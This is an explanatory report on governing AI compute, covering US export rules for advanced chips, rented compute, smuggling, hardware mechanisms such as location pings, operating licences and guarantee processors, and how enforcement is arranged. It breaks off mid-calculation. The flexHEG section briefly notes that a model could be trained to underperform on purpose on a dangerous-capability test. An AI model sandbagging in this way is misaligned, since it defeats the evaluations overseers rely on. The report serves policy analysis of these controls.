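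Before export, an independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered there and have no financial interest in the deal, and it may test a sample from each batch. Testing helps prevent sellers from exporting chips that are faster than the licence allows, but it does not show where the chips go afterwards.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for re-exports to China and for Chinese companies' operations in other countries. It might therefore approve H200s for a Chinese firm's data centre in Shanghai and refuse the same chips for the firm's data centre in Malaysia. One likely reason is that the government can test exported chips and collect money on them when they pass through the United States.

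In principle, the January rule gave the American government more influence over China than a ban would have, because officials could now change how many chips China could buy and on what conditions. But that influence depended on China being willing to buy, and by mid-May no Nvidia chips had reached China under the relaxed policy.

The diffusion framework, which contained the abandoned quotas, had also moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips into a different part of the regulations. After BIS promised not to enforce the framework, some exporters were unsure for a year whether the promise covered the test too, and so whether they needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. On 31 May BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the test still applied everywhere outside the United States,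 because it was older than the framework. Genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise following the rules could keep using their existing chips "until further notice".

### Licences for rented computing power

Chinese companies could still rent access to chips that they could not buy. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over the internet was not subject to its regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Because the export rules covered the delivery of chips and software, they did not apply to a customer in Beijing who logged in remotely without receiving either.

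BIS narrowed this gap with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. The rule attaches the licence requirement to the chip's intended use instead of to the rental itself. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use it to provide "significant" computing power to firms headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. Under American export law, knowing this includes being aware that it is highly probable. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

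"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 units each. Under the same assumptions as the earlier training run example, these chips would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, which is 4% of the old American reporting threshold of 10²⁶. The rule therefore applies to customers far smaller than a frontier developer.

According to Morrison Foerster, the count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones that share work as a unit. An operator therefore cannot avoid the rule by dividing a customer's chips between two connected buildings. A Chinese firm that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies would apparently stay below the threshold at every one. The firm would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could run a finished model for many users.

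The requirement also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre begins to serve Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use, even if it was not involved in the original purchase. Operators that were already doing this when the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot switch off a server in Johor, but it can threaten to withhold the operator's next chips. This threat is much weaker against a company that already has all the chips it wants than against one that plans to expand.

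Exporters cannot use the usual exemption for foreign products with little American content, so building controlled chips into a foreign server does not avoid the rule. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or posts to show on shopping sites and social media, because BIS judged that they do not pose the same threat to national security.

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The provision excludes chips for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent if the exporter meets reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas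 data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these as monthly reports. The exclusion does not cover the control on remote access, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence to serve large Chinese customers.

| Transaction under the November 2026 rule | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company buys H100s for a data centre in Malaysia | Yes, because of the destination |
| An American cloud company ships H100s to its own data centre in Malaysia and serves no embargoed-country firms | No, but the exporter must report |
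| The American company rents 1,000 of those chips to a Beijing developer | Yes, because of the customer |
| A French company in France rents 1,000 H100s to the Beijing developer | Yes, because of the customer |
| The French company rents the developer only 500 and has no other customers from embargoed countries | No |
| The French company uses 1,000 H100s to run a Chinese retailer's product recommendations | No, because recommender systems are exempt |

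The rule therefore favours American cloud companies over local ones in five countries. A Malaysian operator must wait for BIS to approve its chips, while Amazon or Microsoft can bring the same chips into Malaysia without a licence. This has some logic for BIS, which can question and punish an American company more easily than a Malaysian one. The rule is also likely to leave more of the compute in Malaysia under foreign operators, as the diffusion framework would have.

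The rule also puts more pressure on chip foundries, which must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless certain evidence shows otherwise. Designers in countries that face a licence requirement now have fewer ways to provide that evidence. The rule formally rescinds the diffusion framework, but BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

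### Smuggling

Export licences do not stop sellers who ignore them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, cites more than 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025. This may be compatible with Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, because CSET gives the number of chips and Epoch AI adjusts for processing speed. Nvidia's newer B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so the two figures would match if slightly more than a third of 450,000 chips were B200s and the rest were H100s.

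Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers look at court cases, resale offers and mismatches between what a country imports and what its data centres contain, then estimate how much trade left no evidence. This uncertainty affects any assessment of the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggled chips make up 37% of the AI compute in Chinese hands, but its range runs from about 21% to 59%.

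Estimates of total chip smuggling to China could change considerably depending on where one company's servers are. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, that sum would buy 300,000 chips. Any chips that stayed in Malaysia and served Chinese customers over the internet were not smuggled, and before November the export rules did not generally forbid such rentals.

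The case also shows how much American enforcement depends on other governments. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singapore's police inspected the company's sites. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and perhaps onwards, and Malaysia is investigating whether chips left the country. BIS could write the rule alone, but it needed local authorities to inspect the sites. Some members of Congress want chips to report their own location, which would reduce this dependence.

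### China's counter-levers

China can restrict American access to rare earths and refuse to buy American chips. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and magnets containing them. On 30 September 2025, BIS published a rule that extended its restrictions on listed firms to their affiliates. Nine days later, China announced a far wider licensing system than April's. It resembled the foreign direct product rule and would have covered many goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths.

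Each government then suspended its new measure for a year as part of a trade truce, though China kept the licence requirements it had introduced in April. The American suspension runs from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). China thus used its threat to win many Chinese firms relief from an American export control, even though the United States is far ahead in chips.

The truce was still in place in mid-November 2026, when Trump left for Asia expecting to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year. But Tang called the truce fragile. On 17 November, the day after BIS released its rule on remote access, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

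This pressure can affect enforcement without changing any regulation. After Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If that is what happened, Chinese leverage delayed a control that the United States could already have imposed.

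Refusing to buy American chips leaves Chinese developers with less computing power in the short term, but it also avoids the conditions in the January rule, which bind only buyers. China can keep refusing for as long as it is willing to tolerate the shortage. The November rule may make refusal more attractive, because a Chinese firm that comes to rely on rented American chips now has to expect that BIS can cut off that supply too.

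### Arguments for and against acting alone

A state can act faster alone than through a treaty. Trump's announcement about H200s became a regulation in 38 days, and the November rule took effect three days after BIS released it, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the agency skip the usual notice and comment. A treaty among chip-producing states would take years, and a reluctant member could block it. In the meantime, buyers would keep acquiring chips, which could not be recovered by imposing controls later.

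But there have also been long delays. Seventeen years passed between the opinion that left cloud computing outside the export rules and the rule that brought part of it in. The House of Representatives passed a bill to cover remote access before BIS acted. A single state can move quickly once its leaders agree, but it can also leave a known gap open because of a trade negotiation or a dispute between ministries.

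Defenders of unilateral control also point to the leverage it provides. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the November rule as a way to protect America's lead in AI. Unilateral control does give the United States leverage over suppliers and transit countries. Nvidia dropped Megaspeed within about a month of the request for records, and Malaysia's government promised not to let anyone use the country to get around export controls. BIS has told governments that tolerate evasion to expect consequences that could include import restrictions and a lower status in the American export system. As long as American designers supply nearly all AI chips, few countries that want the chips can ignore such a threat.

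Most of the objections concern discretion. Case-by-case review makes decisions hard for applicants to predict and lets a government use approvals as rewards in negotiations unrelated to AI. The January rule allows BIS to disqualify a testing laboratory "at any time and for any reason". The H200 decision combined a security judgement with a 25% fee. A fee does not make dangerous chips safer, and the earlier ban is harder to justify if the chips are safe to sell. A defender could reply that the danger is a matter of degree and that the government was right to charge for a risk it had decided to take, but outsiders then cannot tell whether it refused a licence because of the risk or the price.

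It is unclear who holds this discretion. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a BIS press release, states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Bills in the Senate would let Congress review licences to export advanced chips to China, which would add a domestic check but give foreign governments no say.

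Diversion weakens the case for unilateral control but does not destroy it. Smuggled chips cost more, arrive late and come without the manufacturer's support, so controls slow buyers even when smugglers evade them. But honest companies in Malaysia and Brazil bear the burden of licensing even if determined smugglers find another route. Adding countries to the list one at a time also encourages smugglers to move to countries not yet on it.

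The objection about rival supply chains depends on how long American technology remains indispensable. Every extension of American jurisdiction gives foreign buyers another reason to want chips that Washington cannot control. For now they have few alternatives, and BIS claims authority over some of Huawei's chips as well. Wide controls could cover much of the period that matters most for advanced AI if China needs another ten years to replace foreign lithography and memory, but if it needs only three or four, the United States will have given up customers and influence for a short delay. The longer estimate fits current production figures better, though the controls have given China a strong reason to develop replacements sooner.

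Even the American controls depend partly on other countries. Another Senate proposal would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers, which would be unnecessary if American law were enough by itself. The more the United States relies on allies to withhold machines and on transit countries to search warehouses, the more its unpredictability harms it. A government that has watched the United States announce quotas, abandon them and then single out five countries will be cautious about basing its own policy on American promises.

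Licences from a single state are well suited to slowing the supply of chips to a named rival, but they are a poor basis for rules that other states must trust, because the licensing state can change the terms and exempts its own companies from some of the requirements. An open question is how such a state could bind itself, for example with published criteria and outside review of refusals, while still being able to act within days of discovering that chips have been diverted.

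## Controls built into chips

To find out where Megaspeed's servers had gone, American officials had to ask Nvidia for sales records and inspect Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police. Chips that could confirm their location to a distant server would have made this easier. Researchers have also proposed chips that stop working without a current permission, chips that count their own operations, and a second processor that sits beside the AI chip and enforces rules on it.

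All these mechanisms depend on secret cryptographic keys. Whoever possesses an ordinary chip decides how to use it, but a built-in control gives part of that power to whoever holds the right key, who may be on another continent. The mechanisms differ in how much the key holder can observe or stop, and in what happens if the key holder turns hostile, loses the key or disappears.

### Locating a chip with timed signals

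Ping-based location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a server in a known place. The server sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and returns the signature. The server checks the signature against the chip's public key and records how long the exchange took.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal can go faster. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signals have covered at most 3,000 km, so the chip is within

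300 km/ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

of the server. For a server in Singapore, this rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, and even the Chinese island of Hainan, which is almost 2,000 km away.

The chip is usually much closer than this limit. Light in a glass fibre travels only about 200 km per millisecond, cables seldom take the shortest route, and network equipment and the chip itself add delays. Suppose a chip is 500 km from the server, along 700 km of cable. The signals take 7 milliseconds to go there and back. If processing takes another 3, the server measures a delay of 10 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 1,500 km, three times the real distance.

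These delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. A smuggler can slow down a reply, but it can't travel faster than light. For this reason, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* rates timed signals as harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise. This imprecision matters most near borders. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would have to receive the reply in less than a millisecond to rule out that the chip was across the border. Servers in several cities can narrow the area, but each measurement has the same kind of error.

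The chip holds the signing key, and its manufacturer certifies the matching public key. The server operator learns which chips are switched on and roughly where they are, but cannot see what they are computing or stop them. A hostile operator could use the location data to map a rival's data centres, or falsely report that chips had gone missing. A thief who extracted a chip's key could put it in a small computer in Singapore, which would answer the server while the chip worked in Shenzhen. If the server operator went out of business, the chips would keep working, but nobody would receive new evidence of their location.

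Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, mention a stricter version in which a chip stops unless it can verify that it is near a trusted landmark. If the landmark servers failed, honest data centres would shut down too.

### How well location checks would work

CSET compared timed signals with other ways of tracking chips. In Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise explains that the team examined physical, mail and video inspections, inventory software, and three kinds of geolocation (timed signals, GPS, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to). Only physical inspections and timed signals met all four of the team's criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The rest were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

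To compare costs, the researchers estimated how many diverted chips each method would find in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Timed signals found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. This is strong evidence about which method is cheaper, but it does not show that either would find most smuggled chips. Feldgoise said that timed signals have serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

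Location checks can't show why a chip has stopped responding. It may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or on a network with no outside connection. The CSET researchers therefore regard the checks mainly as a source of leads for inspections. BIS would still need the help of local authorities to enter a building, but it would have a better idea of where to look. It would also need to know which chips should be responding, and IAPS suggests combining location checks with a central chip registry.

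Critics also point out that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company's local customers or an intermediary with ties to China, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. Location checks would therefore do little to enforce the November rule on remote access, under which the customer's headquarters matters as much as the chip's location. A check every few weeks would reveal most large diversions, so export enforcement doesn't need the real-time tracking that the same critics consider infeasible at scale. IAPS found that manufacturers could add timed signals for checking location through software alone, soon and fairly cheaply.

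### Operating licences

An operating licence is a signed permission, usually time-limited, that a chip needs to avoid shutting down or slowing down. Under today's export rules, a government decides once whether a buyer may have a chip, but with operating licences it could reconsider every few weeks for as long as the chip is in use.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design by Petrie that spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block generates a random number, and the licensor signs a licence that includes it, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence. The block checks the signature against a public key that the factory permanently fixed in the silicon. If the signature is valid, the block tops up a usage allowance, which falls as the chip computes. When the allowance runs out, the block disables circuits that the chip needs.

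Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. To remove the control, an owner would have to defeat many blocks, but could physically reach each one because no sealed enclosure protects them.

An allowance of 5.1 × 10²¹ operations would last an H100 30 days at its peak 8-bit speed, or 90 days at a third of that speed. Because the chip counts operations instead of days, it doesn't need a clock that the owner could set back.

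The licensor, which holds the secret signing key, could be the chip's designer, a government or a body that several governments set up. It can stop any chip by declining to renew that chip's licence, and it doesn't need to see what the chip is computing. A hostile licensor could therefore shut down a foreign country's data centres within weeks, which is a far greater power than refusing to sell new chips.

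Anyone who stole the private key used to sign licences could issue them for smuggled chips. The manufacturer could put a new public key into future chips, but chips it had already sold would still accept licences signed with the stolen key unless their designers had included a spare public key.

If the licensor's servers failed, honest users' chips would stop working too, and shorter licences would make this happen sooner. If chips renew their licences only when they expire, and expiry dates are evenly spread, a two-week outage would stop about 16% of chips with 90-day licences and every chip with a 7-day licence. But longer licences would also give smugglers more time. A smuggler who renewed a 90-day licence just before the licensor discovered the theft could use the chip for another three months.

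### Counting operations on the chip

On-chip metering is meant to replace a developer's own estimate of its training compute with a count from the hardware. A counter on each chip counts the operations the chip performs. When a verifier requests the total, the chip sends it as an attestation. The verifier adds up the totals from all the chips and compares the sum with the developer's declared figure.

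The total number of operations on a single chip does not show what the chip was used for. In the earlier example of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run on 20,000 H100s, each chip performs 5 × 10²¹ operations over 90 days. A chip used to answer customers' questions over the same period could record the same total. To distinguish training from this use, the verifier must know which chips worked together on one model and avoid counting the same work twice.

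Some of the necessary hardware already exists. Ansari notes that H100s have counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses, power use and communication between chips. Adapting these would be the cheapest way to build a meter. But engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware, its built-in control software. The counters might be good enough for a domestic rule companies are willing to follow, but their readings would be weak evidence if a developer or government were determined to cheat.

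Here too, the signing key is inside the chip and the manufacturer certifies the key. Whoever reads the meter can see how much a chip has computed but cannot stop the chip unless the design also includes a cap. Ansari cites a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for tamper-proof caps that halt a chip when it reaches a set number of operations.

The most serious danger from a hostile manufacturer would be that it could certify a computer program's key as belonging to a chip. A favoured developer could then use the program to report any totals it chose. A thief with a genuine chip's key could do the same on a smaller scale. If there were no verifier for a while, a meter without a cap would keep counting, and a later verifier could still read the total.

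### The guarantee processor

Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious design, which they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work, which builds on a concept by David "davidad" Dalrymple, one of its four authors. The design would place a secure "guarantee processor" beside an AI chip to verify claims about the chip's use, and the processor might also enforce rules on it. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold both the processor and the AI chip with its memory, and all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip would pass through the guarantee processor.

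A state might want to prove that it trained a model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP without revealing anything else about the model. Each guarantee processor would record its own chip's share of the work and exchange signed messages about it with the other processors. The processors would then combine their records into one signed statement that the total was below the limit. A foreign inspector could check the signature without learning the exact total, the training data or the model's design.

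The guarantee processor could also encrypt a model's weights so that only certain other sealed chips could run it. A developer could then let foreign customers use the model on their own premises without letting them copy it. This is the only one of the four mechanisms that would directly address the theft of weights.

Enforcement is an optional part of the design. The processor's firmware could contain rules, such as a requirement that any model trained above a certain FLOP count have particular safety features, and the processor would block computations that broke them. The chip's owner alone could have the power to change the rules, or a group of states could have to agree on each change. To keep all chips up to date, the processor could require a firmware update every three months, for instance, and block the AI chip if the owner did not install it.

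If someone tries to open the enclosure, a tamper-detection circuit erases the secrets inside, including the key for signing claims, and could also blow microscopic fuses to destroy the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The design uses two kinds of signing key. The key inside the enclosure signs claims about the chip, and its holder's honesty matters little as long as nobody can extract the key. A second key, which authorises firmware updates, gives its holder much more power. Because everything passes through the guarantee processor, a hostile or careless holder could approve an update that blocked lawful work or copied a customer's data. The chip's owner could refuse to install the update, but the chip would then stop working at the next deadline. If the key holder disappeared, every chip with a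 mandatory update would stop within three months. Petrie and colleagues say the baseline rules could irrevocably allow certain workloads, which would at least protect those uses from later changes.

Ansari argues that a single enclosure would be easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but would also be a single point of failure. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the AI chip would slow down if another processor had to inspect all its traffic. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they concede that early versions may have to be less secure and enforce simpler rules. Some rules would be hard to enforce even with perfect hardware. For example, a guarantee processor could confirm that a model had scored poorly on a test of dangerous abilities, but the developer might have trained the model to underperform.

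### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari classified 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, on a scale from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". A mechanism counts as near-term if it needs engineering work but no fundamental research, and as requiring R&D if it is plausible but has no working prototype. When the literature disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. The ratings for monitoring show how much depends on the chip itself:

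| Monitoring mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Currently deployable | Each company sees only its own machines |
| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Deployable if customers cooperate; otherwise near-term | Nobody has systematically tested it against disguised training |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | A customer can spread work over several companies |
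| Measuring a site's power consumption | Deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI | Climate models and other large computations look similar |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D | No working prototype |

Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but the customers were not trying to hide it. Cloud records and power meters can support domestic rules today because a government can question companies and punish those that lie. Rival states can't do this to each other's companies, so they need stronger technical evidence. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most needed to verify treaties are among the least mature. These include on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and enforcement in hardware.

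Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and another 4 years to deploy them widely enough. If the companies had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, they would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034. Ansari warns that this is about as long as chip production may stay concentrated enough for a few governments to insist on the mechanisms.

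Deployment could be faster if the computing power sold each quarter keeps doubling every nine months. If every new chip had the mechanism, equipped chips would make up about 60% of the world's AI compute after one year and 97% after four. The remaining chips would still be a problem, since 20,000 old H100s are enough for the 10²⁶ FLOP training run in the earlier example. An agreement that relied on new chips would therefore need another way to track old ones.

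Researchers also disagree about how secure the hardware must be. Petrie and colleagues want enclosures that can withstand a state's attempts to open them. Ansari argues that tampering only has to leave evidence, as with the seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency places on nuclear material. Evidence is enough if other states will respond to it, and it is a more realistic goal for the next few years. It is much less useful when the chip is supposed to prevent the violation, because the owner may have finished training the model by the time an inspector finds a broken seal.

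### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require location checks by law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced a version on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). One of the House sponsors is Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. Reuters reported that he had earlier planned a bill that would also prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act concentrates on finding diverted chips, so it would do more to help the American government track chips than to help it stop their use.

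The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. As far as practicable, the mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has diverted the chip. The requirement would apparently not cover chips that are already abroad and stay where they are.

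The Commerce Department would choose among mechanisms such as inspections, written assurances from companies and timed signals. The choice matters because a company's assurance would add little to the promises buyers already make. Rehman also objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced, so a smuggler could borrow chips to show the inspector and then return them.

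By early December 2026, the act was part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The bill also contains the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The first would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The second would press allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment. The House had not yet voted on 9 December, but *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days. Support had grown after senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China.

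The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, however, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could meet the requirements, and that their reaction to technical safeguards was "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

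Foster's account comes from a sponsor of the bill and nobody has confirmed it, but Nvidia's conduct makes it more plausible. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor chips across their data centres. On 1 December 2026, two days before Huang's public hearing, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool to verify the identity and location of its products for BIS audits. This undermines the claim that tracking is infeasible, though it does not show that the tool would work against a skilled smuggler. The CSET researchers rejected inventory software as not secure enough, and a customer who wants to hide chips controls the computers that run the software.

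Supporters argue that better tracking would allow more exports. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, argues that without it BIS must either impose broad restrictions, which drive buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. The argument depends on BIS relaxing its licensing rules for countries where the checks work. The bill's supporters cannot guarantee that, so a Malaysian data centre could end up subject to both tracking and the licence requirement.

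### The backdoor dispute

Proposals to track exported chips have already damaged trust in the chips. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, which the US government had just allowed it to sell to China again. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its products had backdoors (hidden ways around a system's normal security controls) that would allow remote access or control.

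Nvidia also publicly rejected kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. It argued that any secret backdoor, even a well-meant one, is a dangerous weakness that engineers should remove (Taipei Times, 2025). But in the same week Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, confirmed that American officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips for better location tracking. Even if the H20 had no backdoor, Nvidia could not promise what the American government would require of its next chip.

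China's government has its own reasons to raise the alarm, since doubts about Nvidia help Huawei. But the concern has some basis, because a Chinese company that installed chips with American operating licences would give a rival government the power to shut it down. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing protested when American lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and the two related bills to the defence bill in July 2026.

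To address the concern about hidden functions, Petrie and colleagues would make the whole flexHEG design open source and auditable. Chinese engineers could then check that a location mechanism only returned a signature and had no command for stopping the chip. Because publishing a design does not prove that the factory followed it, Petrie and colleagues also want every party to be able to monitor the supply chain of the enclosures and guarantee processors.

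Openness does less to answer Nvidia's objection to kill switches, because an off switch whose design is public can still be stolen or abused. Buyers could read the code for an operating licence and still depend on the licensor to renew it. Location checks and simple meters avoid this problem because they don't require anyone to be able to switch the chip off. For licences and mandatory updates, designers still have to decide how long a chip can run between renewals or updates. The period must be short enough to stop a cheat in time, but long enough for honest users to cope if the key holder fails or turns hostile.

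## Centralised and distributed enforcement

Enforcement is centralised when one body decides on violations and can act on them. It is distributed when several bodies, firms or devices each decide or act on part of the system. Operating licences can distribute the checking while keeping authority centralised. If a million chips in forty countries all need licences signed with the same key, each chip checks its own licence, but whoever holds the key can stop every chip.

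### Four dimensions

Systems of compute control can be compared by who writes the rules, where compliance is checked, who decides that someone has broken a rule, and who can cut off compute. The US government, for example, writes its rule on remote access and decides who has violated it, while exporters and data-centre operators around the world must identify their customers.

The table below compares six systems on these dimensions. Two are proposals for worldwide limits on training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes gathering AI chips into monitored facilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a combination of chip controls, registries and licensing rules that would let governments halt training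 above a certain scale.

| System | Who writes the rule | Where the checking happens | Who decides on a violation | Who can cut off compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American remote-access rule | One government | At exporters and data centres in many countries | BIS | BIS (new chips only); each operator (its own machines) |
| A cloud company's terms of service | Each company | In the company's data centres | The same company | The same company |
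| Operating licences with one key | The licensor | On every chip | The licensor | The licensor |
| Guarantee processors with several approvers | A group of states | On every chip | Each chip, automatically | Each chip, automatically |
| Monitored facilities | States that join the treaty | At each facility | The treaty's institutions | Whoever controls a facility's power supply |
| Compute Pause Button | An international body or a group of states | On chips, in registries and through audits | A national regulator or treaty body | The same body, by refusing licences; chips that reach a cap |

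All six systems check compliance in many places, but only the cloud companies' rules are written by many separate parties. The systems differ most in who could shut down an honest user, by mistake or on purpose (last two columns).

### The case for centralising

When every country sets its own limit, a developer can train wherever the limit is highest. A single rule removes this option and is easier to update, which matters because limits on training compute have to fall as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model matches an earlier level of performance with fewer operations. Twenty regulators would have to make each change at about the same time, or developers could train in whichever country was slowest to lower its limit.

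Centralisation can also make a shutdown faster. Koopmanschap and Barten base their model of a control regime on the monitored facilities that Scher and colleagues propose. In their model, every chip is in one of these facilities, and inspectors at first have continuous physical access. Tamper-proof cameras watch the machines, instruments measure power use and network traffic, and inspectors can rerun part of a declared computation to see whether it produces the declared result. If inspectors still cannot tell what some chips are doing, the operator switches those chips off and the inspectors verify that they stay off. As a last resort, the operator cuts the power to the whole facility from a single point.

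This last step makes the regime robust because it works even if every sophisticated verification method fails. It also takes minutes, whereas a chip with a 90-day operating licence may keep running for three months after the licensor refuses to renew it.

Centralising chips would also reduce the number of sites to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If each site needed ten inspectors, covering the larger sites would require at most about 13,000 people, while covering every site above 0.1 megawatts would require at least 100,000.

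The strongest argument for centralised enforcement is that some violations are invisible to anyone who sees only part of the system. A cap on each chip has the same weakness as an on-chip meter, because it cannot distinguish a share of a large training run from ordinary inference. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could divide a large run into pieces that each stay under a cap, and conclude that caps would need coordinated checks across many machines, perhaps through central licence servers.

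Scher and colleagues try to close this gap by registering even small clusters. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists the main limits in their agreement. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and above 10²³ for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would remain legal under monitoring, and states would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At a third of their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would need

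10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × ⅓) ≈ 9.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or three years, to reach the banned amount. An unregistered cluster would therefore be of little use for illegal training, as long as it worked alone.

### The case for distributing

Centralisation also concentrates the consequences of failure. Suppose that any body with the power to stop chips has a 2% chance each year of doing so wrongly, because of a hack, a technical fault or a hostile takeover. If one body controls all the world's AI chips, there is a 2% chance each year that they all stop. If ten independent bodies control a tenth each, the chance that at least one of them fails is

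1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%,

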